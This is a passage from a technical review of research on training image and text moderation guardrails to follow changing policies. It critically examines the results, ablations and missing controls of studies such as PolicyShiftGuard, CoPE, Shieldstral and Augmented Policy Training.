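Huang and colleagues ran each comparison many times and took the median. On an outside test set with more varied sources, adding the edited versions to the 1,700 originals improved results, but training on the 8,300 ordinary examples did just as well, so the benefit came from the extra data rather than the pairing. They cite a study of reading comprehension with a similar result, in which edited examples were worthwhile only if they were cheaper to write than new ones. For natural language inference, they assume that both kinds take about equally long to write.

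Part of the reason may be that pairs are repetitive. The set with edits contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size.

On most tests for particular weaknesses, models trained on the two large sets again scored about the same. The exception was a test that adds "and false is not true" to a sentence, which leaves its meaning unchanged. The model trained on pairs did worse on it than the model trained on 8,300 ordinary examples, and worse even than the one trained on only 1,700. Joshi and He later measured a similar effect, with accuracy on the same kind of test falling from 57.5% to 49.6%. They found that this probably happened because most sentences with a negation were already contradictions in the original data, and the editors made this imbalance worse by adding "not" or "no" to create contradictions. The pairs therefore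 strengthened this accidental pattern, although they removed some others.

Joshi and He's other results help explain why studies disagree. Pairs beat the same number of ordinary examples on inference only when there were fewer than about 2,000. With more data, ordinary examples caught up and then did better, presumably because they kept adding new kinds of sentence while the edits repeated the same few kinds. The starting model mattered too. Pairs raised BERT's accuracy on the outside test from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is within the variation between runs, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

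Sentiment may also be an easier case because a small vocabulary of praise and criticism determines the sentiment of most reviews, and a modest number of edits can cover much of that vocabulary. Inference depends on actions, numbers, places and many other details. Moderation rules probably vary in the same way. A ban on visible licence plates depends on a single recognisable object, while a ban on hate speech depends on who says what about whom. Pairs should be more reliable for rules like the licence plate ban.

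### False alarms on harmless mentions of identity

Hate speech detection is also an area where a narrow set of edits could hurt people. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers for sexism and hate speech with and without edited examples. The edited examples replaced some of the originals and made up half of the training data for hate speech and a quarter for sexism.

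They tested the classifiers on hateful and non-hateful tweets that mention gender or another identity, and on HateCheck, a set of short test cases that cover specific difficulties. Each cell in the table gives BERT's result without edited examples, then with them. False alarms are a percentage of the harmless texts, and misses are a percentage of the sexist or hateful ones.

| Test | False alarms | Misses |
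|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets that mention gender | 16 → 37 | 64 → 33 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32 → 49 | 57 → 41 |
| Hate speech, tweets that mention an identity | 36 → 43 | 44 → 24 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24 → 8 | 35 → 13 |

False alarms rose in three of the four tests, and more than doubled for tweets that mention gender. A simpler linear classifier had more false alarms in all four. People who write these posts may be describing their own identity or reporting abuse, so removing the posts could silence some of the people a platform means to protect.

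The type of edit seems to affect how many false alarms a model raises. A worker can make a sexist tweet harmless by replacing "women" with a word that has nothing to do with gender. A model that learns from many such pairs will treat "women" as a sign of sexism, but the word makes a tweet sexist only in combination with an insult, and plenty of harmless tweets contain it. When Sen and colleagues trained models on one type of edit at a time, edits to identity words generally led to the most false alarms. Mixing them with other edits, such as added negations, reduced false alarms without lowering F1.

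The exception in the last row fits this explanation. More than half of the edits in the hate speech data changed emotional words, for example from hatred to affection. BERT trained on those pairs correctly allowed "I absolutely adore Muslims", while the version trained on unedited data blocked it.

Sen and colleagues are right to warn about false alarms, but their figures don't show that pairs made the classifiers worse overall. Misses fell in every test, and F1 rose. A lower threshold would also reduce misses and increase false alarms, so the pairs may mainly have made the models more likely to block. In two of the three tests where false alarms rose, misses fell by more, which suggests that the models also became better at telling the two classes apart. On the HateCheck sexism cases, the rise in false alarms nearly cancels out the fall in misses. Comparing the models at thresholds that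 give equal false alarm rates would show whether they became better at separating the classes, but Sen and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Safe twins for unsafe images

*SafetyPairs* applies the same approach to images. The researchers used an image-editing model to remove whatever broke the policy from unsafe images in LlavaGuard, an existing safety dataset. An automatic check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the remainder by hand. About 22% of attempts succeeded, yielding 1,510 pairs.

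The pairs were somewhat harder to classify than LlavaGuard's own images. The researchers gave eight general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, an image and the policy, and asked for a verdict. Accuracy on the pairs ranged from 58% to 73%. Every model scored lower on the pairs than on LlavaGuard, by 0.2 to 5 points. The paper describes a consistent drop of about 5 points, which is larger than these results show. The most common mistake was to call both images in a pair safe. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

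Some of these mistakes start before the model applies the policy. A vision-language model first uses an encoder to convert an image into a list of numbers. The two images in a pair often had nearly identical encodings, and the more similar the encodings were, the more often one of the models, LLaVA 1.5, got the pair wrong. If the encoder omits the decisive detail, such as a small insulting gesture, no training loss applied to the later parts of the model can recover it, so the encoder itself would have to change.

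The training experiment used linear probes, which are very small classifiers trained on an encoder's output without changing the encoder. The researchers trained a separate probe for each category of harm, starting with 2 to 32 images per class. They then added safe twins of the unsafe images to the training set and tested the probes on held-out LlavaGuard images. Adding the twins improved both F1 and a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on the threshold, with four encoders.

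This is encouraging for developers with very few labelled images, but it is limited evidence that the pairing itself helps. The twins made the training sets larger, and *SafetyPairs* doesn't describe a control that adds the same number of ordinary safe images instead. That control removed the advantage of pairs in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The sample sizes are also in the range where Joshi and He found pairs most useful, so the gains might shrink with thousands of images.

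The probes used an ordinary training loss and took only an image as input, so the experiment did not test a pair loss or a change of policy.

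## Whether the pair loss helps when the policy changes

The experiments with fixed rules offer little evidence about a pair loss and none about policy changes. Song and colleagues tested both with PolicyShiftGuard, an image guardrail trained in two sizes. It follows policies far better than the general-purpose models it started from, but most of that improvement comes from a first stage of training that doesn't use the pair loss.

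### The training and its overall result

PolicyShiftGuard starts from the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. In stage 1, the model trains for four epochs on 3,000 examples in which the order and numbering of the policies vary randomly, and the category number in the correct answer changes to match.

Half of the 3,000 examples are blocks and half are passes. In 2,000 of them, changing one policy would flip the answer, and the other 1,000 are clear cases. The examples use only 1,703 images, so some images repeat. Stage 1 therefore probably contains some boundary pairs already, though it trains on each example separately with cross-entropy.

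Stage 2 is BP-Adapt, whose 1,908 policy pairs include 14 policies that stage 1 didn't use. The table gives percentages averaged over PolicyShiftBench's two splits, one with familiar policies and one with held-out policies.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 73.8 | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 52.6 | 20.6 | 4.8 |
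| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The training raised F1 ten times as much for the 7B model as for the 3B model, but mostly because the untrained 3B model blocked most images, while the untrained 7B model passed most of them. PSS rose by more than 60 points for both.

PolicyShiftGuard-7B has the highest average F1 and PSS of the systems Song and colleagues tested, but its lead in F1 depends on the familiar policies. On held-out policies, Gemini 3 Flash Preview has higher accuracy (78.3% against 69.9%) and F1 (74.2% against 67.0%), while PolicyShiftGuard-7B has a higher PSS (70.4% against 55.9%). PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy on familiar policies is 86.3%, nearly the same as the human reviewers', but on held-out policies it is 20 points below theirs.

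### Other benchmarks and speed

Song and colleagues also tested the guardrail on two image benchmarks that they didn't build. UnsafeBench labels real and AI-generated images under one fixed policy. SafeEditBench, from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, uses five policies, so it is more relevant here. The SafeEditBench column gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "block" and "pass".

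| Model | UnsafeBench, F1 | SafeEditBench, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 41.7 | 48.7 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 48.0 | 41.0 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 62.4 | 45.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 61.0 | 55.1 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 64.1 | 61.7 |

The result on SafeEditBench is impressive. PolicyShiftGuard-7B is 13 points ahead of its base model and 16 points ahead of SafeGuard-VL, which comes from the same paper as the benchmark. On UnsafeBench, its lead over SafeGuard-VL is less than 2 points.

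Song and colleagues summarise the transfer results with an overall score of 69.9% for PolicyShiftGuard-7B and 52.5% for SafeGuard-VL. PolicyShiftBench counts for half of that score. On the two outside benchmarks alone, PolicyShiftGuard-7B still leads clearly, averaging 62.9% to SafeGuard-VL's 54.0%. But the comparison leaves out the stage-1 model, so it can't show whether BP-Adapt contributed to the transfer.

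PolicyShiftGuard-7B is also fast, taking 164 milliseconds per decision, compared with 273 for its base model, about 1,040 for GPT-5.4 and almost 6,000 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The last two run on other companies' servers, so the comparison with them is rough. PolicyShiftGuard is faster than its base model because of its short output format, usually five tokens or fewer. The pair loss doesn't affect speed, because it is used only during training.

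### The case for the pair loss

Song and colleagues reran stage 2 without the pair loss to find out what the loss contributes. The table shows average F1 for each version of the training.

| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 20.6 |
| Stage 1, policies in fixed order | 64.6 | 65.7 |
| Stage 1, policies randomised | 65.8 | 72.9 |
| Randomised stage 1, then stage 2 without the pair loss | 56.1 | 59.2 |
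| Randomised stage 1, then full stage 2 | 66.7 | 76.9 |

Removing the pair loss lowers F1 by 10.6 points for the smaller model and 17.7 points for the larger one. Song and colleagues report that PSS also drops substantially. They conclude that the benefit of stage 2 doesn't come from extra data alone, because the version without the pair loss used the same data.

They also varied the weights of the pair, label and category loss terms for the 7B model, and average F1 and PSS changed only slightly. They take this as a sign that the improvement comes from the form of the training rather than from careful tuning.

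This is a reasonable argument against the view that any further training on boundary cases would have done as well. But the table also shows that stage 2 without the pair loss is worse than no stage 2 at all. It lowers F1 by 9.7 points for the 3B model and 13.7 points for the 7B model. Song and colleagues acknowledge this, but it changes the meaning of the ablation. Most of the 7B model's 17.7-point difference is damage that the pair loss prevented, and only 4.0 points are an improvement over the model before stage 2. For the 3B model, the improvement is 0.9 points.

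The damage is puzzling because stage 2 makes just 120 updates at a tenth of stage 1's learning rate, and cross-entropy on correctly labelled pairs should teach the model something useful about them. One possible explanation is forgetting, in which training on new material erodes what a model learned earlier. The 3B model's results fit this. After stage 2 without the pair loss, its F1 on held-out policies had fallen from 46.4% to 41.9%, which implies a much larger drop on familiar policies, from 85.2% to about 70%.

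It is less clear why a pair loss would protect against forgetting. The full version of stage 2 still includes the cross-entropy term, and adding a pair loss doesn't cancel the cross-entropy gradients. Perhaps the pair loss separates the pairs quickly, leaving less for cross-entropy to correct.

The two runs may also differ in more than the pair loss. Song and colleagues describe one experiment as removing the pair loss, and in the next sentence mention "direct continuation on additional boundary prompts". If both descriptions refer to the same run, it may also have left out the label and category terms, in which case removing the pair loss would be only one possible cause of the drop.

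### What stage 2 adds to stage 1

This table shows how adding stage 2 after stage 1 changes the model, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to use BP-Adapt. Each cell gives the percentage after stage 1, then after both stages.

| Model and policies | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, familiar | 86.1 → 86.6 | 85.2 → 85.6 | 76.2 → 79.0 |
| 3B, held-out | 60.7 → 61.1 | 46.4 → 47.8 | 52.2 → 50.5 |
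| 7B, familiar | 88.3 → 86.3 | 87.8 → 86.8 | 83.1 → 73.8 |
| 7B, held-out | 67.2 → 69.9 | 57.9 → 67.0 | 57.5 → 70.4 |

Stage 2 made almost no difference for the 3B model. Its largest effect was a 2.8-point gain in PSS on familiar policies. Held-out PSS, which BP-Adapt is supposed to improve, fell slightly.

The 7B model changed much more. Its held-out PSS rose by 12.9 points, which is the best evidence in the experiment that BP-Adapt helps with new policies, but its PSS on familiar policies fell by 9.3 points. The average over both splits rose from 70.3% to 72.1%, so about 65 of the 67 points that PolicyShiftGuard-7B gained over its base model came from stage 1.

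This trade-off might be acceptable to an operator who expects to rewrite policies often, but one with stable policies would do better to stop after stage 1.

Even the gain on held-out policies looks smaller when the final model is compared with one trained in a single stage with the policies in a fixed order. The final model's held-out PSS is only about 3 points higher, though its average F1 is 11 points higher. Randomising the policies in stage 1 raised the 7B model's average F1 by 7.2 points but lowered its held-out PSS by 9.7 points, from about 67.2% to 57.5%, so stage 2 mostly made up for that drop. Song and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that randomisation alone isn't enough for stable adaptation. Applying BP-Adapt directly after fixed-order training would show whether the pair loss can do more than reverse it.

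### Better judgement or a lower threshold

PSS rose on held-out policies but fell on familiar ones, which is odd for a method meant to make a guardrail attend more closely to its policy. A general shift towards blocking could produce the same pattern.

It is possible to check for such a shift because each split has equal numbers of block and pass cases. If $A$ is accuracy and $F$ is F1, both as fractions, then

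$$\text{recall} = \frac{F(1-A)}{1-F} \qquad \text{false block rate} = \text{recall} - (2A - 1)$$

where the false block rate is the share of permitted cases that the guardrail blocks. Applied to the 7B model, these formulas give approximately the following counts, again after stage 1 and then after both stages.

| Policies | Violations caught, of 500 | Permitted cases blocked, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
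| Familiar | 421 → 450 | 38 → 87 |
| Held-out | 226 → 306 | 54 → 107 |

After stage 2, the model blocks more images, both violating and permitted. On held-out policies, it catches 80 more violations and wrongly blocks 53 more permitted images. On familiar policies, it catches 29 more violations but wrongly blocks more than twice as many permitted images as before.

Lowering the threshold of the stage-1 model would also have caught more violations at the price of more false blocks. A standard measure from signal detection theory helps to separate a change of threshold from a real improvement. It assumes that the scores of block cases and pass cases each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and it estimates how many standard deviations apart the two curves are:

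$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{recall}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false block rate})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Moving the threshold leaves $d'$ unchanged, while better discrimination raises it. On held-out policies, $d'$ is 1.12 after stage 1 and 1.08 after stage 2. On familiar policies, it falls from about 2.4 to 2.2.

By this estimate, stage 2 lowered the 7B model's effective threshold but didn't make the model better at separating violations from permitted images. Under held-out policies, the model caught 45% of violations and passed 89% of permitted images after stage 1, compared with 61% and 79% after stage 2. PSS rewards a balance between these two rates. The threshold had been too high for the held-out policies and about right for the familiar ones, which would explain why PSS rose on the held-out split and fell on the familiar one.

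The estimate is crude because it combines seven risk categories that may have quite different score distributions, and it doesn't compare the same image under two policies, whereas PSS does. BP-Adapt could have improved those comparisons without improving the overall separation. A fair test would choose a threshold for each model that gives both the same false block rate, then compare their PSS, but Song and colleagues report only the decisions the models printed.

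A drift in the threshold would not be surprising, because the pair loss doesn't depend on where the two scores lie relative to the threshold. If lowering the stage-1 model's threshold gives similar results, operators can skip stage 2.

### A privacy rule that works in reverse

PolicyShiftGuard's errors on held-out policies are very unevenly distributed. The table gives percentage accuracy by risk category.

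| Category | Cases | PolicyShiftGuard-3B | PolicyShiftGuard-7B | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 66 | 83.3 | 95.5 | 89.4 |
| Violence | 169 | 71.0 | 76.9 | 62.1 |
| Regulated goods | 113 | 85.8 | 72.6 | 91.2 |
| Brands and copyright | 169 | 47.3 | 80.5 | 56.2 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 255 | 73.3 | 80.8 | 83.1 |
| Privacy | 150 | 10.7 | 15.3 | 92.0 |
| Text in images | 78 | 71.8 | 75.6 | 90.9 |

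The 7B model clearly fails on privacy, getting only 23 of the 150 held-out cases right (15.3%), compared with 90.6% under familiar privacy policies. The only held-out privacy policy is for a bank's identity checks, and it blocks all images except those that show an identity document or bank card.

Almost all 150 cases seem to be images that the guardrail should block, since Qwen3.5-2B, a small model that caught no violations anywhere in the split, scored 0.0% on them. PolicyShiftGuard-7B therefore lets through about 127 images that the bank's policy forbids, roughly two thirds of the violations it misses under held-out policies.

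The training data helps explain this mistake. PolicyShiftGuard was trained on four privacy policies, for social media, street maps, property listings and product reviews. All four block identity documents and allow images that show no personal information. The bank's policy reverses both decisions. A guardrail that has learned to detect personal details, and to use the policy only to decide which ones violate it, will get nearly every case wrong under the bank's policy.

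More pairs of the same kind probably wouldn't help. Privacy already has more pairs in stage 2 than any category except violence. One pair might show a QR code that the property site blocks and the review site allows, which teaches the guardrail to check whether the policy lists QR codes. But in every privacy pair, the presence of something triggers the block. To make the guardrail handle the bank's policy, a developer would need pairs in which the *absence* of something triggers the block. Gemini's 92% suggests that the policy's wording isn't the obstacle.

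Without the privacy cases, PolicyShiftGuard-7B would have an accuracy of 79.5% on held-out policies and Gemini would have 75.9%, so Gemini's lead in accuracy comes entirely from the privacy rule. PolicyShiftGuard-7B's failure on the privacy cases barely affects its PSS, because so few of them can form a flip pair.

The regulated goods category has the opposite problem. The model that caught no violations scored 97% on the category's held-out cases, so nearly all of them are permitted. PolicyShiftGuard-7B wrongly blocks about a quarter of these images and does worse than the 3B version, which fits the general shift towards blocking. Song and colleagues don't report the stage-1 model's results by category, so we can't tell which of these errors stage 2 introduced.

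### How new the held-out policies are

The bank's policy also matters because it is the clearest example of an unfamiliar kind of rule. Other held-out policies mostly rearrange familiar parts. They cover the same seven categories, refer to the same attributes and follow the same format, with a context, a principle, a list of blocked content and a list of allowed content.

Stage 2 also introduces some of the clauses that the held-out policies use. The held-out policy for text in images is an anti-spam rule that blocks scams and web links. Both text policies in stage 1 allow scam text, so a model trained only on stage 1 has never been trained to block it. The two text policies that Song and colleagues added for stage 2 both block scams. Better results on the anti-spam rule could therefore come from learning about scam clauses rather than from the pair loss. The run without the pair loss used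 the same policies and still did badly, but the model in that run also lost much of what it had learned in stage 1, so the run isn't a good test of what the new policies contribute.

Some held-out prompts may not be entirely new either. A prompt with the bank's policy can pass only images that show an identity document or bank card. Either all 500 permitted cases in the split show one, which seems unlikely, or many of the prompts pair the held-out policy with a familiar privacy policy. Song and colleagues don't specify which.

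The policies in the experiment are mostly in English and have a clear, regular structure, which the paper lists as a limitation. The experiment didn't test policies in other languages, long policies written by users or policies in the style of legal documents. The model card for PolicyShiftGuard's 3B version also lists unfamiliar policies, languages and types of image as possible causes of failure. Real policies tend to be longer and messier than the ones in the benchmark, so the held-out results are probably somewhat optimistic.

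### Short answers and written reasoning

Song and colleagues also trained versions of the guardrail that write out their reasoning before the verdict. In stage 1, these versions used the same 3,000 examples with an explanation added to each. A language model wrote each explanation after receiving the correct answer, using three sentences to cover the image, the policy and the decision.

In stage 2, the reasoning versions used reinforcement learning instead of BP-Adapt. The model received a reward of +2 if both its verdict and category were right, −2 if it correctly blocked an image but named the wrong category, and −3 if its verdict was wrong or its output was unreadable. A second model then judged the reasoning behind fully correct answers and adjusted their reward by up to 0.75 in either direction. The table shows average F1.

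| Training | 3B, short answers | 3B, reasoning | 7B, short answers | 7B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 65.8 | 61.5 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| Both stages | 66.7 | 61.1 | 76.9 | 64.6 |

Short answers did better in every comparison and take much less compute to produce. Song and colleagues conclude that training the decision directly is more useful for this task than training free-form explanations.

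The stage-1 comparison supports this fairly well because the examples are the same. One exception is that the 3B model had a slightly higher F1 on held-out policies with reasoning (49.5%) than without it (46.4%), although its PSS there was 10 points lower with reasoning. The stage-2 comparison is harder to interpret because it changes both the answer format and the training method. Testing BP-Adapt with reasoning, or reinforcement learning with short answers, would separate the two effects.

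These results also concern brief explanations that a model wrote to fit a known answer. Reasoning raised the PSS of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger model with no training on this task, so the results don't show that reasoning in general is unhelpful.

### The missing controls

None of the ablations in *PolicyShiftGuard* tests whether matching the pairs helps, although the abstract says they confirm that matched pairs are "essential for stable policy adaptation". The versions with and without the pair loss both trained on the 1,908 matched pairs and differed only in the loss.

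A researcher could test whether the matching matters by keeping the pair loss but shuffling the partners, so that a blocked image has to score higher than an unrelated image that should pass. The image's effect on the score would then no longer cancel out, and the loss could fall just because one image looks more dangerous than the other. If shuffled pairs worked equally well, the benefit would come from comparing scores in general, and developers would not need to build matched pairs.

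Another useful control would be to train stage 2 with cross-entropy alone but mix in examples from stage 1, a common way to reduce forgetting. If this version matched BP-Adapt, the pair loss would be one of several ways to avoid the damage. Training for longer with cross-entropy would test whether the pair loss mainly saves time.

The experiment also lacks repeated training runs. Song and colleagues evaluated each trained PolicyShiftGuard model three times and report a standard deviation of 0.0 for accuracy, F1 and PSS. As they explain, this reflects variation in evaluation but not in training. Fine-tuning the same model again with a different random seed can change its results by a point or more, so the 3B model's gain of 0.9 points in F1 could easily be chance.

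The 12.9-point gain in held-out PSS is harder to dismiss. If each of the 152 images in the held-out split were an independent trial, the difference between two models would have a standard error of 5 or 6 points, less than half the gain. But this calculation leaves out the randomness of training, and the same model's 9.3-point drop on familiar policies is almost as large relative to its own standard error.

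A smaller concern is that the test data may have influenced the design. During supervised training, Song and colleagues monitored two sets of 100 examples whose file names suggest they came from the test splits. They also compared loss weights on PolicyShiftBench. They don't say whether they used either to choose the final model. If they did, its scores on held-out policies are somewhat too high.

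Most of these checks would take little compute. Stage 2 took 41 minutes for the 7B model on four A100 GPUs, and testing the result on all 2,000 cases took 12 to 13 minutes on one. Five repeated runs with different seeds would need about three and a half hours of training. The code, data and policy rules are public, and the 7B model as it was after stage 1 is available on FriendliAI's *PolicyShiftGuard-7B-RP-SFT* page. Anyone with access to that model and the finished one can compare them at equal false block rates without training anything.

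## Policy-sensitive training without a pairwise loss

Training on cases with opposite labels may be enough to make a guardrail use its policy, even without a loss that compares them. This could explain PolicyShiftGuard's results more simply than the pair loss does. The first stage of its training used ordinary cross-entropy and produced about 65 of the 67 points that the 7B model gained in PSS, which supports this explanation. Several other teams have trained guardrails on opposite labels without a pair loss. If those guardrails follow new policies well, a pair loss isn't necessary, although it might still have helped.

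### The same text under contradictory policies

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) call their method contradictory example training. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, on triplets of a policy, a text and a label. The same text appears under many policies, often with opposite labels, so a model that judges the text alone can't fit the data. The resulting guardrail, CoPE, reads any written policy and answers with a single token, 0 or 1. The paper doesn't state the training loss and describes no term that compares one example with another.

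The policies cover seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. For each area, the researchers wrote a moderate policy and four variants that range from very permissive to very strict. In some areas, they also made three to five small edits to each of the five policies, such as removing one group from the list that a hate speech policy protects.

The small edits are probably more valuable than the strictness levels. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that contradictory labels make it impossible to succeed without following the policy's instructions, but with strictness levels alone, a classifier can still use the shortcut of rating how strict a policy sounds. Two policies that each leave out a different group rule out this shortcut, because each policy allows insults against the group it leaves out and prohibits insults against the other group.

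Contradictory labels are useful only if each label follows clearly from its policy, so Chakrabarti and colleagues also developed **Binocular Labeling**, a method for finding vague wording in a policy. They wrote a policy and had a language model paraphrase it. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, then labelled the same texts under both versions. The researchers accepted the labels that matched. When two labels differed, a person chose the one that fitted the original policy better, and the researchers revised the policy to remove the ambiguity. They repeated this until the labels from the two versions agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

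This is an efficient way to use reviewers' time, and it would help anyone who builds policy pairs. It would probably have flagged the ambiguous dating-app policy in PolicyShiftBench. However, it measures only whether one tool gives stable answers, which can still be wrong. If SafetyKit misreads both versions in the same way, nobody reviews the label. In one place, Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the 0.9 threshold as agreement among human readers, but their procedure compares two sets of AI labels.

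The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for the five areas with reported results. Ethos is a public hate speech dataset, and the other tests are the researchers' own.

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 | 80 |
| Hate speech, Ethos | 84 | 84 | 74 | 82 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | 49 | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 | 85 |
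| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 | 52 |

CoPE matches or beats GPT-4o on every test, which is impressive for a model that fits on one graphics card. But its clear wins are all on the internal tests, whose labels come from the same process as its training data. On Ethos, it ties with GPT-4o and is only two points ahead of ShieldGemma, which has a fixed list of harms. GPT-4o scores very low on harassment because it catches only 17% of violations, with no false blocks, so a lower threshold might have closed much of that gap.

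The test used texts and policies that were not in the training data, but the held-out policies were randomly selected from the same family of variants, so the training set probably contains close variants of each one. None of the results show how often CoPE is right under both policies when the correct label flips between them. Chakrabarti and colleagues also didn't train a version of Gemma on the same texts without the contradictions, so their results show that the whole recipe works well but not that the contradictions are the reason. The two lead authors work at Zentropi, a company that sells moderation tools, which is another reason to want an independent test.

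### Changing the question

In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter guardrail that takes its policy as a single yes-or-no question about a text or image, such as whether it promotes violence. They used about 54 million examples and plain cross-entropy on the one-word answer.

Many of the examples are effectively policy pairs. A text that promotes violence appears once with a question about violence, answered "yes", and again with a question about another harm, answered "no". For about 4.4 million of the examples, a language model rewrote a harmless text so that it violated one category but not a closely related one, and wrote a question about each. In one example, a message encourages someone to set a building on fire while people sleep inside. The guardrail has to answer "yes" to the question about physical violence and "no" to the question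 about the related category.

This design avoids the weakness of CoPE's strictness levels. The training data includes texts that violate each category. If violence and kidnapping are neighbouring categories, switching the question from one to the other changes the labels of violent texts in one direction and those of kidnapping texts in the opposite direction. As with the slogan and scam posters, a guardrail therefore has to match the text to the question.

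About 30% of the question phrasings for images are also inverted, for example by asking whether an image is safe from violence, so the answer is "yes" when something is absent. Inverted questions are an easy way to train a classifier on rules like the bank's policy that PolicyShiftGuard failed on, though the experiments in *Shieldstral* don't test whether they help with such rules.

The researchers measured what each part of the training contributed, using a validation set whose categories they designed separately from the training categories. Precision, recall and F1 are percentages from the paper. The last column, calculated from the reported accuracy, is the share of "no" cases that the model wrongly answered "yes".

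| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | False "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 8 |
| Public datasets and generated texts | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 | 53 |
| Merged model | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | 13 |

The generated texts raised F1 by 23 points, but mostly by making the model output "yes" more often. The correct answer is "yes" in about 64% of the validation cases, so a model that always output "yes" would have an F1 of about 78%. The generated texts raised $d'$, a measure of separation that doesn't depend on the threshold, from about 1.3 to 1.6.

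The last row shows a bigger improvement, with a $d'$ of about 2.2, and required no further training. Calvi and colleagues blended the weights of three models: the one trained on all the data (60%), the one trained only on public data (30%) and a general-purpose version of the base model (10%). Blending seems to have kept the fine distinctions learned from the generated texts while undoing the bias towards "yes".

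PolicyShiftGuard's F1 dropped by 10 to 14 points when its second stage ran without the pair loss. Shieldstral's F1 on the validation part of Aegis 2.0, an ordinary safety dataset, fell by only 1.4 points when the generated texts were added to its training data, and blending recovered about two thirds of that. Shieldstral's drop was smaller probably because it trained on old and new examples together, whereas PolicyShiftGuard trained on the new ones afterwards. The comparison is loose because the models and data differ, but it suggests that mixing in earlier examples could prevent much of the drop without a pair loss.

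Shieldstral's F1 was 91.3% on the final test set, which different language models generated. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 94.1%, but it is nearly seven times as large and generates reasoning before its answer. The test set consists of content pairs, in which the question stays fixed and the text changes. The result shows that Shieldstral can tell related harms apart under unfamiliar questions, but the test doesn't directly measure whether the verdict on one text changes when the question does. A question that names one harm is also much easier to apply than a policy with exemptions, or the bundles of seven policies in PolicyShiftBench.

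### Guardrails that do worse than their base models

CoPE and Shieldstral were built for changing policies. But most guardrails that accept a policy in the prompt were trained on one fixed set of categories, and this training may have made them worse at following new policies. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), most of them at Bloomberg, tested this in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* by comparing five guardrails with the general-purpose models they were built from. Their main test of an unfamiliar policy covers risks in financial services, such as giving partial advice or disclosing confidential information. The table shows F1 as a percentage, first on Aegis 2.0, which has familiar categories, and then on the financial policy.

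| Guardrail | Familiar, guardrail | Familiar, base model | Financial, guardrail | Financial, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 73 | 72 | 58 | 54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 77 | 83 | 65 | 81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 84 | 82 | 65 | 81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 84 | 84 | 70 | 80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 85 | 83 | 83 | 86 |

Four of the five guardrails did 3 to 16 points worse than their base models on the financial policy. The smallest Llama Guard was the exception, although Liu and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent. They suggest the guardrails had overfitted to their training policies.

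That is probably part of the explanation, but the guardrails also block less readily. ShieldGemma 2B made almost no false blocks on the financial test but missed 52% of the violations, while its base model missed only 28% with slightly lower precision. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the difference. The larger Llama Guard also did worse than its base model on familiar categories, so the new policy doesn't explain all of its deficit.

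Ordinary fine-tuning can reduce a model's ability to follow new policies, so a method that beats ordinary fine-tuning may only be restoring the lost ability. Evaluating any training method therefore requires a comparison with the model before fine-tuning.

### Editing the policy

Liu and colleagues' solution, Augmented Policy Training (APT), copies each training example and changes the policy in the copy. They started with 24,096 user prompts from Aegis 2.0 and used the doubled set for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

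The first of two kinds of change deletes one to five categories from the policy at random and renumbers the rest. It never changes the verdict, because at least one of the categories an unsafe prompt violates must stay. This teaches the model to read the current list when it names a category.

The second makes a safe prompt unsafe by editing the policy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet either rewrites a category or adds a new one so that the policy covers the prompt. For example, asking whether it would be fine for humans to eat any animal is safe under the original policy but unsafe under a new category on the ethical treatment of animals. The original and edited versions form a policy pair, and in all 7,752 pairs the prompt is blocked only under the edited policy. Liu and colleagues didn't edit policies to make unsafe prompts safe because an unsafe prompt may violate several categories, and it is hard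 to edit all of them reliably.

Pairs that all flip the same way make a shortcut easy to learn, and the ablations suggest that the model learned it. The table shows results on the financial policy for Llama 3.2 1B.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| The same examples, duplicated | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
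| Deleted categories only | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Edited policies only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Both (APT) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

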